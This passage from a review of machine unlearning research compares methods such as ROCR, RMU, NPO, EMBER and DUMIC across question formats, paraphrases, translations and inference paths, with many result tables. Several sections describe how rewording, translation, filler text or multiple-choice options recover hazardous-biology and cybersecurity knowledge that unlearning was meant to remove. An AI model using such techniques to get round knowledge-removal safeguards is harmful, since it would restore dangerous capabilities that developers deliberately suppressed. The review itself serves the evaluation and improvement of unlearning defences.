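ROCR takes its measurement at a subject's name, but many subjects that developers want to remove don't have one. A question about hazardous biology might mention a virus, a laboratory technique or a piece of equipment without using the word "bioweapon". A developer could redirect hundreds of technical terms one by one, but would then have to list everything in advance again. Many of the terms would also have harmless uses, so redirecting the name of a common laboratory method would affect medical researchers at least as much as anyone planning an attack.

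Ye and colleagues report no experiment on a broad subject, and they don't compare ROCR with RMU. RMU can handle broad subjects because it needs only texts. Li and colleagues also used it to remove economics and law from Zephyr, using textbooks as the forget sets. Accuracy on economics fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, while accuracy on econometrics, which the model was supposed to keep, fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Accuracy on law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was also supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

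## Tests that change the question format

How well an edit stops a model from recognising Stephen King usually depends on whether a user asks an open question, offers four options or wants the answer one letter at a time, though the format shouldn't matter. Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias. A method works well on questions that resemble its training examples and poorly on others that need the same knowledge. They built a benchmark to measure the bias and used it to compare ROCR with four text-based methods.

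### Four ways to ask about one person

The benchmark is called ORT, for out-of-distribution robustness testing, and covers 200 well-known people. Gradient ascent and NPO train on a short biography of the person. Refusal tuning trains on questions about the person, and DPO on a request for a biography. The test then uses four formats:

| Format | Example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What pseudonym has Stephen King published under? | Bachman |
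| Fill in the blank | Stephen Edwin King (born 1947) is an American ___ | author |
| Multiple choice | The same kind of sentence, with the options author, actor, musician and painter | A |
| Spelled answer | The pseudonym question, to be answered character by character | B, a, c, h, m, a, n |

The multiple-choice questions test the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the questions that require spelled-out answers test the same facts as the open questions. A difference in scores within either pair should therefore come from the format, not the difficulty of the facts. Multiple choice and spelling also make the model produce tokens whose probability no text-based loss has lowered. For example, "B_a_c_h_m_a_n" is made of different tokens from "Bachman", although both spell the same name.

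The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Ye and colleagues used the same four formats to test knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage drop in this probability, first for the target knowledge and then for the retained knowledge. A minus sign means the probability rose.

| Model and method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled answer |
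|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, gradient ascent | 42.5 / 8.4 | 49.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 8.3 | 14.6 / 4.2 |
| NPO | 46.8 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 6.9 | 17.3 / 5.3 |
| Refusal tuning | 58.1 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 29.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 19.2 / 13.9 |
| DPO | 48.9 / 33.0 | 27.3 / 20.4 | 4.4 / 1.2 | 11.6 / 6.1 |
| ROCR | 71.5 / 3.5 | 59.6 / 7.8 | 24.5 / 3.1 | 28.7 / 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 42.5 / 16.1 | 41.2 / 16.0 | 3.0 / 1.2 | 54.8 / 41.5 |
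| NPO | 53.1 / 27.4 | 55.2 / 31.6 | 3.5 / 0.8 | 79.5 / 71.6 |
| Refusal tuning | 33.1 / 13.5 | 24.5 / 35.4 | 11.4 / 12.2 | −3.2 / −7.4 |
| DPO | 36.2 / 15.8 | 38.1 / 29.1 | 10.8 / 11.0 | 51.4 / 45.4 |
| ROCR | 59.0 / 7.2 | 44.9 / 6.4 | 18.7 / 1.9 | 22.2 / −3.2 |

Refusal tuning shows the bias most clearly. In Llama, it cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on open questions, the format used in training, but by 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 6% on multiple choice. The 58% figure is misleading, because the probability also fell by 48% on open questions that the model should still have answered.

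Gradient ascent and NPO train on a biography, which doesn't favour any type of question. They did about equally well on open and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much worse when the answer was a letter or a spelled-out word. In Llama, NPO's effect dropped from 53% on fill-in-the-blank questions to 20% on the matching multiple-choice questions, and from 47% on open questions to 17% on the matching questions with spelled-out answers.

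NPO seems mainly to have removed Mistral's ability to spell answers. Its 80% drop on spelled answers looks like the best result in the table, but the retained knowledge also fell by 72% in that format. Mistral was already poor at spelling, giving the right answer a probability of only 27% before unlearning.

### Net forgetting

Subtracting the drop in retained knowledge from the drop on the target gives a rough measure of net forgetting. It treats the loss on retained knowledge as general damage that would have hit the target anyway. In percentage points:

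| Model and method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, gradient ascent | 34 | 28 | 12 | 10 |
| NPO | 40 | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| Refusal tuning | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| DPO | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| ROCR | 68 | 52 | 21 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 26 | 25 | 2 | 13 |
| NPO | 26 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Refusal tuning | 20 | −11 | −1 | 4 |
| DPO | 20 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
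| ROCR | 52 | 38 | 17 | 25 |

ROCR scores highest on both models and in all four formats, often by a factor of two. On multiple-choice questions with Mistral, it achieves 17 points of net forgetting, while no text-based method achieves more than three. This is the best evidence so far that acting on a concept can remove more knowledge than lowering the probability of a text.

ROCR's concept-level target may not explain all of its lead. Its edit avoids directions that ordinary text uses, which should limit its loss of retained knowledge. The comparison doesn't include gradient difference or any other method that pairs gradient ascent with training on a retain set. ROCR's developers also designed the benchmark, and its questions give the person's full name, which suits an edit triggered by the name.

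The question format also affects measurements of collateral damage. Refusal tuning and DPO hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice tests, but clearly lowered their scores on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. A developer who checks for side effects only with MMLU would therefore miss most of the harm from a refusal-based method.

### How much a method forgets, and how evenly

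A method could cause more forgetting than its rivals in every question format and still have an effect that depends heavily on the format. With ROCR, Llama's score drops by 71% on open questions but by only 25% on multiple choice. Such a gap would be surprising if the model no longer recognised the person.

Guessing accounts for part of this. Llama started at 71.5% and chance is 25%, so complete forgetting would show up as a drop of 65%, not 100%. ROCR brought the probability down to 54.0%, and the share of the possible distance that it covered is

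$$\frac{71.5 - 54.0}{71.5 - 25} \approx 0.38$$

The fairest comparison is with the fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts, where ROCR's drop was 60%. Its multiple-choice drop was 25%, and allowing for guessing raises that to 38%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The blanks can be guessed too, since many of the Americans described in such sentences are authors. If we could correct for that, ROCR's fill-in-the-blank drop would rise and the gap would widen again. Redirection also makes the 25% floor for guessing inexact for ROCR.

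Spelled answers have no such list of options, yet ROCR's effect was also less than half as large on them as on the matching open questions, 29% against 71%. Guessing may still play some role, since a model given "B_a_c_h_m_a" can probably finish the name without knowing anything about King. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The table below shows another measure of evenness, the share of a method's net forgetting that remains when the question format changes. A value of 1 would mean that the change made no difference.

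| Model and method | Multiple choice ÷ fill in the blank | Spelled answer ÷ open question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| ROCR | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| ROCR | 0.43 | 0.49 |

In Llama, ROCR's forgetting is no more even across formats than gradient ascent's when the question becomes multiple choice, and only somewhat more even when the answer has to be spelled. ROCR produces about twice as much forgetting as gradient ascent in each format, but loses about the same share of its effect when the format changes. In Mistral, ROCR is far more even on multiple choice, mostly because gradient ascent and NPO barely worked there. The chance floor lowers the multiple-choice figures for every method, so it can't explain the differences between them.

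Ye and colleagues' title says that unlearning should be form-independent, and ROCR only partly achieves this. The argument for concept-level methods assumed that a model handles a concept with the same internal machinery whatever the question. If that were fully true, an edit that blocks answers to most open questions would also block answers to most multiple-choice questions. Perhaps a partly redirected vector still carries enough information for the model to pick King's profession from a list, but not enough to name it without options.

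### The same questions with and without options

Suslik and colleagues, who developed EMBER, compared formats across several concept-level methods. They started with 100 open questions for each of 18 concepts, had a language model write three plausible wrong answers to each question, and shuffled the four options. Both versions ask for the same fact. One question asks for Harry Potter's middle name, and its multiple-choice version offers James, John, Sirius and Lily. The open version shows whether the unlearned model can produce the answer, and the multiple-choice version shows whether it can recognise it.

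Even before unlearning, the models did better with options. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 67.1% of the open ones, as judged by another language model. To compare the two formats, Suslik and colleagues correct the multiple-choice scores for guessing:

$$\text{share of knowledge left} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 25}{\text{accuracy before} - 25}$$

For open questions, they divide the accuracy after unlearning by the accuracy before it. Applying both formulas to Llama's average scores gives the last two columns below.

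| Method | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions (%) | Share left, multiple choice (%) | Share left, open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 67.1 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 6 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 20 | 7 |
| SNMF | 43.8 | 10.7 | 32 | 16 |
| EMBER | 45.8 | 35.8 | 35 | 53 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 3 | 16 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 6.7 | 7 | 10 |

Judging by raw accuracy, every method seems to leave less knowledge accessible through open questions than through multiple choice. After the correction, this remains true for CRISP and SNMF, which left two or three times as much accessible through multiple choice. EMBER on its own left more accessible through open questions in Llama, and about half in either format in Gemma-2-2B. RMU removed nearly all the knowledge in both formats in Llama, but in Gemma it left 38% accessible through multiple choice and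 14% through open questions.

A model without the relevant knowledge would probably score a little above 25% on some of these questions. One asks which subgenus SARS-CoV-2 belongs to, and the answer is "Sarbecovirus". A model with no knowledge of the pandemic could choose this option because it starts with the same three letters as "SARS-CoV-2". Such clues would make the multiple-choice scores overstate how much knowledge is left, though not by enough to explain the larger gaps.

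### Tuning on one format and testing on the other

All the settings in that comparison had been chosen using multiple-choice questions. For each concept, Suslik and colleagues tried 144 combinations of settings for most methods and picked the one with the best combined score for forgetting, retained knowledge and coherent writing. They then repeated the process for eight of the concepts, this time choosing the settings with open questions. The table gives accuracy on the erased concept, in percent:

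| Model and method | Multiple choice, tuned on multiple choice | Multiple choice, tuned on open questions | Open questions, tuned on multiple choice | Open questions, tuned on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 86.2 | 86.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| RMU | 25.2 | 24.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| CRISP | 38.3 | 61.0 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| SNMF | 38.2 | 65.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| PISCES | 51.5 | 76.0 | 5.3 | 11.0 |
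| EMBER | 50.5 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 74.2 | 74.2 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| RMU | 43.2 | 41.5 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| CRISP | 28.7 | 58.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| SNMF | 45.2 | 57.2 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| PISCES | 60.5 | 66.8 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| EMBER | 45.0 | 50.5 | 25.0 | 26.8 |

Settings tuned on multiple-choice questions also worked on open questions, where every method except EMBER ended below 20% accuracy. Settings tuned on open questions mostly failed on multiple choice. With CRISP tuned this way, Llama still answered 61% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38% under the multiple-choice settings. The most extreme case was PISCES, which cut Llama's accuracy on open questions from 74.5% to 11.0% when tuned on them, but left its multiple-choice accuracy at 76%. Someone who tested that model only on open questions would conclude that it had lost nearly all its knowledge of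 the concept, when it could still use most of that knowledge to recognise correct answers.

This changes how to read the original PISCES evaluation, in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested concept accuracy only with open questions and reported that Llama kept 7.7% of its original score. Here the open score after multiple-choice tuning is similar, at 7% of the original, but multiple-choice accuracy is 51.5%. The difference probably arises because PISCES makes MLP layers suppress words that belong to the concept, while a multiple-choice answer is a letter such as "B", which isn't one of those words.

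The asymmetry may arise simply because tuning on multiple-choice questions selects harsher settings, rather than because forgetting generally transfers from multiple choice to open questions. Lowering multiple-choice accuracy takes a stronger edit, whereas a gentle one is enough to stop the model from writing the answer. If the developer tests only open questions, the combined score therefore favors the gentler edit. The results for CRISP and PISCES fit this explanation. Tuning them on open questions left Llama with higher accuracy on open questions about the target than tuning on multiple choice did, but it also preserved much more knowledge of related subjects (62% instead of 34% on open questions, for CRISP).

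Targeting a concept doesn't by itself make forgetting independent of the question format. Of the methods that edit the MLP layers, RMU was the most consistent, and its scores hardly depended on how the researchers had tuned it, yet it is also the method that can least be said to target a concept. PISCES selects features because they represent the concept, but its results depended most on the format.

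Where an edit acts may matter more than how precisely it defines the concept. RMU disrupts the model's internal vectors while the question is still being processed, and EMBER changes the concept's tokens as they enter the model. Both act before the model has begun to form any particular kind of answer. PISCES instead changes what the MLP layers contribute to the output. EMBER's scores also changed little between the two kinds of tuning, although it has only one setting to adjust and so is harder to fit to a format. SNMF is a partial counterexample, because it edits the keys that respond to the input as well as the value vectors, and its multiple-choice accuracy in Llama still went from 38% to 65%.

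Adding EMBER to the other methods reduced their dependence on format. With open-question tuning, it lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 61% to 38% for CRISP, from 65% to 41% for SNMF and from 76% to 44% for PISCES. It didn't help RMU in Llama, where accuracy rose from 24% to 30%.

Suslik and colleagues did not test gradient ascent or NPO. Their results show how concept-level methods compare with each other in withstanding a change of format, but not whether any of them withstands it better than a text-based method would.

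### Comparisons that include gradient ascent and NPO

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, have those baselines. They applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the WMDP biology material, and tested each model both by letting it choose an option and by letting it write an answer. A second language model then judged whether the written answer implied the correct one. The original model's written answers passed this test 70% of the time. The results after unlearning were:

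| Method | Written answers that imply the correct one (%) |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 3 |
| NPO | 2 |
| RMU | 16 |
| DPO | 24 |
| ELM | 38 |

Two other judges produced the same ranking. On multiple choice, NPO, the text-based method, matched RMU (28% versus 27%), after beating it in the other format.

However, NPO's low score for written answers partly reflects broken text. Asked about a risk of obtaining virus particles, the NPO model repeated "@nate". Fan and colleagues also found that NPO had lowered the model's scores for the letters A to D to similar values, far below those of meaningless tokens. RMU's scores stayed closer to the original model's, though the four letters were in a different order. Its answer to the same question didn't make sense either, but it used ordinary English words. NPO's MMLU accuracy was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU, and the text-based methods lost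 even more on tasks where the model had to write, such as following instructions. When Fan and colleagues ranked all twelve methods on forgetting and usefulness in both formats, RMU came first.

These results show that unlearning with a text-based objective can also change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, if the training is strong enough. NPO trained on many biology texts lowered multiple-choice accuracy almost to chance, as gradient difference had in Che and colleagues' tests, but the model could hardly write afterwards. In ORT, which used far fewer texts, all about one person, the model still gave the right option a probability of 57% after NPO.

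ELM's 38% is surprising after its strong multiple-choice results elsewhere. It suggests that a model can fail to pick the right option and still write the right answer. But Fan and colleagues group ELM with the refusal methods, which also did worse than the others on multiple choice in their tests. For that group, they had GPT-4o rewrite the forget texts as questions and answers. If they trained ELM on these instead of on prose, their version differed slightly from the one its developers tested.

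The two formats in this study may also be more similar than they sound. In the printed example, the original model's written answer begins with "B.", which suggests that the options were still in the prompt. If so, the test changes only how the model gives its answer, whereas Suslik's open questions remove the options.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) tests models on TOFU's invented authors in several question formats. Its results also suggest that a model can appear to have forgotten something because it is damaged. After gradient ascent and gradient difference, Llama-3.1-8B assigned zero probability to the missing words in sentences about the forgotten authors. But it scored 26% on multiple-choice questions about the authors it was meant to remember, about the same as guessing among four options. RMU scored 24% and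 NPO 39%. The researchers ran most of these methods with default settings, and all but NPO had already reduced the model's general usefulness to zero in the ordinary format, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform when tuned well.

The method proposed there scored 56% on the same questions and is built largely from text-based parts. It applies gradient ascent to the old answer, trains the model on a safe replacement and on a retain set, and limits weight changes to directions that the retained texts hardly use. ROCR uses the same kind of restriction to protect other knowledge. Removing the restriction from the new method lowered its usefulness score on TOFU's ordinary questions from 0.69 to 0.61, while removing the training on the retain set lowered it to zero. So text-based methods can also use at least part of what gives ROCR its good results on retained knowledge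 in ORT.

The same method also kept hazardous-biology accuracy between 24% and 25% when the questions were in English, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. This is encouraging because changing the language changes nearly every token in the question. But the researchers tested only their unlearned version of Zephyr-7B, and the original model may already have done worse in the other three languages than in English.

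### Training on more than one format

If forgetting depends on the format of the training examples, a developer could try adding more formats to the training data. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this with DUET, which trains a model to behave as though a prompt had told it to forget. They turned their Harry Potter questions into passages for the model to continue. The version of DUET trained on questions still did better than the other methods they tested, but a version trained on statements to match the new test did even better.

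Preparing a model for a known test is much easier than preparing it for an unknown one. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested the harder case with claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote up to eight questions per claim: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and questions that ask whether a stated reason explains an assertion. They split the questions into two sets, trained the model to forget one set, and tested it on both.

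Most of the forgetting was limited to the questions used in training. Training OLMo-3-7B with gradient difference on the first set of computer science questions lowered its accuracy on that set from 94% to 58%, but only from 89% to 88% on the second set. Training Llama-3-8B on the second set instead lowered its accuracy there from 78% to 38%, and from 94% to 89% on the first set. Guessing can't explain why accuracy fell so much more on one set than the other, although it limits how far these averages can fall, because it gets about half of true-or-false questions right.

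NPO with a retain term was a clear exception. It made Llama forget both sets of medical questions, although it trained on only one. Accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on the training set and from 56% to 15% on the other. The same happened with the retracted claims. But this text-based objective again damaged the model more widely, with MMLU accuracy dropping from 65% to 47% after training on the medical claims and to 51% after training on the retracted ones. The 15% is also lower than we would expect from guessing if the four types of question were about equally common, so the model may have learned to avoid the right answers or to stop answering in the required form.

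Paul and colleagues report that forgetting was stronger with more reworded questions per claim and with simpler formats, such as true or false. They tested no method that edits internal representations. Neither they nor Fan and colleagues tested ROCR, so the evidence that it outperforms gradient ascent and NPO across formats still comes from the benchmark that ROCR's developers built.

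## Tests that reword the question or ask for an inference

Adding four options to a question changes the task but still tests the same fact. A user can also keep the task and refer to the fact differently. They might reword the question, call Stephen King the author of *The Shining* instead of naming him, or ask something that the model can answer only by combining his birth year with another fact. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Erasing Without Remembering* that unlearning should cover this implicit knowledge as well as the training examples, and they built UGBench, a benchmark to test whether it does.

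### One fact, five probes

UGBench covers reworded questions, questions with a replaced subject, reversed relations and one-step inferences. *OFMU* (2025), which introduces an unlearning method of the same name, adds questions that take two or three steps. For King's birth year, the full set could look like this:

| Probe | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
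| Reworded question | What is Stephen King's year of birth? | 1947 |
| Replaced subject | When was the author of *The Shining* born? | 1947 |
| Reversed relation | Which American horror novelist was born in September 1947? | Stephen King |
| One-step inference | Who was US president when Stephen King was born? | Harry Truman |
| Multi-step inference | Who was US president when the author of *The Shining* was born? | Harry Truman |

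Text-based and concept-level methods should do worse on different probes. Gradient ascent on "Stephen King was born in 1947" lowers the probability of "1947", which is still the answer when the question is reworded or its subject is changed. A model that has only learned to avoid that token could pass both probes. It would be more likely to fail the last three, because no term in the loss lowers the probability of "Stephen King" or "Truman" as an answer. ROCR depends on the name, so it should do better on the reworded question and the one-step inference than on the three probes that leave the name out.

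The later probes are also harder for a model that has forgotten nothing. It may know King's birth year but not who was president at the time, or it may never have been able to identify the person from the date. So a wrong answer counts as forgetting only if the original model answered correctly.

A model can also infer the erased fact from other facts it still knows. If it has lost King's birth year but knows that he turned 50 in 1997, it can work out the year by subtraction and then answer the question about Truman, which depends on that year. A correct answer would therefore show that the fact is recoverable, even if nothing remains of the original memory.

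### What survives a rewording

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes UGBench's results and other recent work as showing that erased facts can persist through paraphrases and logical associations. Yamashita and colleagues had already found that training on triplets alone left one direction of a relation largely intact.

*OFMU* compares several methods on harder questions about TOFU's invented authors, 5% of whom the model was meant to forget. NPO's forgetting score (higher is better) was 0.41 on reworded questions, 0.34 on multi-step questions and 0.33 on questions asked in a second language and answered in English. The model's general usefulness was also slightly lower in the last two tests, so a loss of ability can't explain why it forgot less in them. SimNPO had the same weakness.

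RMU, which disrupts the model's internal vectors, left the model more useful than NPO did in these tests but made it forget less. This is evidence against the idea that any method acting on internal representations will carry over to inferences better than a text-based one. It is weaker evidence about methods with a more precise target, because in TOFU, RMU has to separate some invented authors from others described in very similar prose.

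Some types of rewording also give the correct answer a higher likelihood than others do. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares nine types of English paraphrase after unlearning with SimNPO in three model families, Aya, Qwen and Llama. For each question, the researchers compared the types in pairs to see which gave the correct answer a higher likelihood. Changing a modal verb did so in 67.6% of its comparisons, adding or removing a subordinate clause in 58.8%, and changing the type of sentence, for example from a question to an instruction, in 58.1%. These were the top three types in all three families. Changing the word order gave the higher likelihood in only 41.7% of its comparisons.

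Most of this ranking existed before unlearning, though. Modal-verb changes won 77.7% of their comparisons in the original models, so their advantage shrank after unlearning. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the percentages would average about 50% however much knowledge SimNPO had removed. They are useful for choosing test questions, since a test that only shuffles the word order will probably miss some of the knowledge that other rewordings bring out.

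### Questions in another language

Translation is an extreme form of rewording. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) gives examples in which NPO, applied in Indonesian, removed the knowledge from both Indonesian and English answers. After NPO in English, the model still answered in Indonesian. The effects of gradient difference spread further between languages than those of NPO, but also unevenly. Perhaps training in Indonesian changed something that both languages use, while training in English mainly affected English wording, but these examples aren't enough to confirm this.

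*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds broadly the same pattern for gradient ascent, NPO and DPO. Forgetting tends to carry over better between languages that share a family or a script, and from languages the model knows well. It can also carry over from a language the model knows poorly to one it knows well. Text-based unlearning can therefore extend beyond the exact tokens in the forget set, but a developer can't count on it reaching every language.

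### Reworded and translated multiple-choice questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, offer the most detailed independent comparison on reworded multiple-choice questions, covering RMU and LLMU but not ELM. The version of LLMU they used combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a loss that keeps predictions on a retain set close to the original model's. They trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget either WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity or biology in general, using Wikipedia articles. Then they translated the questions, replaced technical terms with common words, turned questions into poems or put filler text in front of them. They also tried adding five answered questions on another subject to the prompt, leaving the test question unchanged.

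Doshi and Stickland report that simple changes of this kind can increase accuracy more than tenfold. The largest increases start from very low scores. The researchers had chosen versions of each model that scored below 20% on the original questions, which is worse than guessing. A model can score that low only by avoiding the right answers or by often failing to answer. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on just the questions the model answered, and dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share it answered. The table shows the cases in which translating the questions or changing their vocabulary raised accuracy most. Each cell gives accuracy on the original questions, then on the reworded ones.

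| Model, method and subject | Change | Overall accuracy (%) | Share answered (%) | Accuracy when answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU, hazardous biology | Bengali | 18.5 / 25.4 | 27 / 76 | 68.9 / 33.3 |
| Zephyr, RMU, hazardous biology | Hindi | 14.6 / 29.3 | 37 / 91 | 39.1 / 32.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU, general biology | Telugu | 9.7 / 29.8 | 25 / 96 | 38.6 / 31.2 |
| Llama, LLMU, hazardous biology | Hindi | 3.0 / 37.4 | 5 / 77 | 59.4 / 48.6 |
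| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | Farsi | 1.0 / 17.8 | 2 / 38 | 51.4 / 46.8 |
| Llama, RMU, cybersecurity | Technical terms removed | 6.0 / 16.4 | 18 / 60 | 33.6 / 27.4 |

In every row, the models answered far more of the reworded questions but got a smaller share of their answers right. The rewording mainly got the models to respond, and whether it exposed any knowledge depended on the method. In the RMU rows, accuracy on the answered questions was between 27% and 32%, not far above guessing. After LLMU, Llama still got 48.6% of its answers right on hazardous biology, and on cybersecurity it matched the original model's 46.6%. Zephyr did little better after LLMU than after RMU.

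So in Llama, the text-based method seems to have left more knowledge that a translated question could recover. This evidence is limited because a model that answers only some questions may be answering the easier or less technical ones, and because the published figures show only the most successful rewording for each model, not the average effect. LLMU also damaged Llama's general ability more after training on WMDP, so its weaker forgetting didn't come from gentler training.

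Two other evaluations include ELM. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tests ELM and RMU on WMDP biology questions with filler text, rephrasings, replaced terms and translations, but doesn't compare them with a text-based method. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compares ELM with two such methods, NPO and SimNPO, as well as with RMU and a method called OrthoGrad. But its robustness score is the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks achieves, so it doesn't measure how the methods compare when a user just rewords the question. There is no direct comparison of ELM with gradient ascent or NPO on ordinary paraphrases, so ELM's advantage over text-based methods remains untested on the simplest of the five probes.

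### Recovering a fact from its neighbours

Wang, Niu and colleagues study how a model can reconstruct a fact after unlearning. Suppose a Harry Potter fan's model no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. If it still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it can infer the relationship, and it can do the same through their mother, Molly. Each such chain of facts is a supporting path. The model needs every fact $t$ on a path $P$, so the researchers set the path's confidence to that of its weakest fact:

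$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} C(t)$$

The work that introduced Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC) defines deep unlearning as reducing the model's confidence in the target and in every supporting path below a threshold. DUMIC keeps the training objective the same and changes only the forget set.

The first stage searches for paths from Ron to Ginny. DUMIC prompts the original model for facts related to Ron, collects the people and things named in its answers, and prompts it for how each is connected to Ron. It repeats this from each new name until it reaches Ginny or a maximum number of steps. The model's answers don't include everything it associates with a name, so DUMIC also uses the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading likely words from the model's intermediate layers. Including these words raised the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376 in Gemma4-31B and from 2,218 to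 2,618 in Qwen3.5-27B.

Many paths are useless because two people can be connected through facts that imply nothing about their relationship. In the second stage, another language model checks whether the facts on each path are enough to infer the target. DUMIC then tests the original model on each fact with a multiple-choice question that has four options plus "Unknown".

The third stage chooses which facts to erase. Forgetting all of them would break every path but also remove a lot of harmless knowledge. DUMIC instead looks for a cut, a set of facts that includes at least one from every path, and picks the cheapest:

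$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the original model's confidence in fact $t$, so the method tends to remove facts with lower confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the confidences are 0.9 for Arthur being Ron's father, 0.6 for Arthur being Ginny's father, 0.8 for Molly being Ron's mother and 0.7 for Molly being Ginny's mother. Removing either child's two parent facts would break both paths, but the total confidence is 1.3 for Ginny's and 1.7 for Ron's, so the method removes Ginny's. The model can keep the facts about Ron's parents, but a request to forget the sibling relationship also removes the two facts about Ginny's parents.

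### Gains from a better forget set

To test this, Wang, Niu and colleagues used language models to extract 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books. For each of the two models, they targeted the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, which makes recovery a bigger problem than for typical facts. They then trained on the targets alone, on the targets plus all the supporting facts DUMIC had found, or on the targets plus the cut. For Qwen, the three forget sets had 100, 616 and 236 examples.

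The main score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the path's confidence. Each cell in the table below gives this path score, followed by the share of answers that stayed the same for neighbouring facts that don't support the target, both in percent.

| Model and objective | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
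|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 79.9 / 88.5 | 96.3 / 70.7 | 92.6 / 74.5 |
| NPO | 79.4 / 88.9 | 96.5 / 64.7 | 92.6 / 77.7 |
| SimNPO | 80.6 / 85.4 | 94.6 / 65.2 | 90.5 / 78.0 |
| Gradient difference | 83.9 / 87.3 | 93.7 / 74.2 | 93.6 / 78.1 |
| NPO with a retain term | 55.5 / 94.8 | 94.7 / 61.3 | 88.3 / 89.1 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 55.2 / 88.8 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 69.0 / 90.5 |
| NPO | 56.8 / 89.7 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 70.0 / 90.0 |
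| SimNPO | 41.9 / 89.8 | 80.9 / 79.0 | 68.7 / 90.5 |
| Gradient difference | 10.7 / 97.6 | 20.8 / 94.0 | 49.1 / 94.8 |
| NPO with a retain term | 38.7 / 92.6 | 99.9 / 19.6 | 58.3 / 84.4 |

The cut raised the path score for every objective in both models and made the choice of objective matter less. In Qwen, the best and worst of the five objectives were 28 points apart after training on the targets alone, but only five points apart with the cut. In Gemma, the gap fell from 46 points to 21. Similarly, when Yamashita and colleagues had the model write its own forget set, better texts helped much more than switching from gradient ascent to NPO.

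Some of the improvement comes from having more training examples. When the researchers enlarged Qwen's target-only set to the same 236 examples, NPO's path score rose from 79.4% to 89.3%, three-quarters of the way to the 92.6% it reached with the cut. The larger set accounted for about half of the gain for NPO with a retain term and about a third for gradient difference. With sets of equal size, choosing supporting facts still improved every objective by 3 to 17 points, but it always erased some neighbouring knowledge. Gradient ascent, for example, gained 5.5 points on the path score and lost 11 on neighbouring facts.

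The path score is only indirect evidence about inference, because it measures whether the model retains the facts needed to infer the target, not whether it can make the inference. DUMIC also trains the model to forget some of those facts. A ruined model also scores well. Gemma got perfect scores after gradient ascent and NPO on all supporting facts, but none of its answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same, and it scored zero on a reasoning benchmark.

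Training on the targets alone had already broken or weakened most of Qwen's supporting paths, so text-based unlearning can spread to related facts. How far it spread depended heavily on how much of the model could change. When low-rank adapters replaced full training, gradient ascent's path score after training on the targets alone fell from 79.9% to 10.9%. The score for gradient difference fell to −64.3%, meaning the model became more confident about many of the supporting facts. The cut raised these scores to 78.9% and 54.8%. This is another reason to use the same adapters when comparing ELM with a text-based method.

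Better coverage can clearly account for some of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to a new objective. The size of its contribution is unknown, because Wang, Niu and colleagues tested only text-based objectives, and nobody has run ELM, PISCES or ROCR on the same supporting paths. Coverage also gets harder as the number of targets grows. With the cut, the average path score in Qwen fell from 99% for 50 targets to 92% for 100 and 73% for 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the paths for the additional targets. For SimNPO it fell to 49%.

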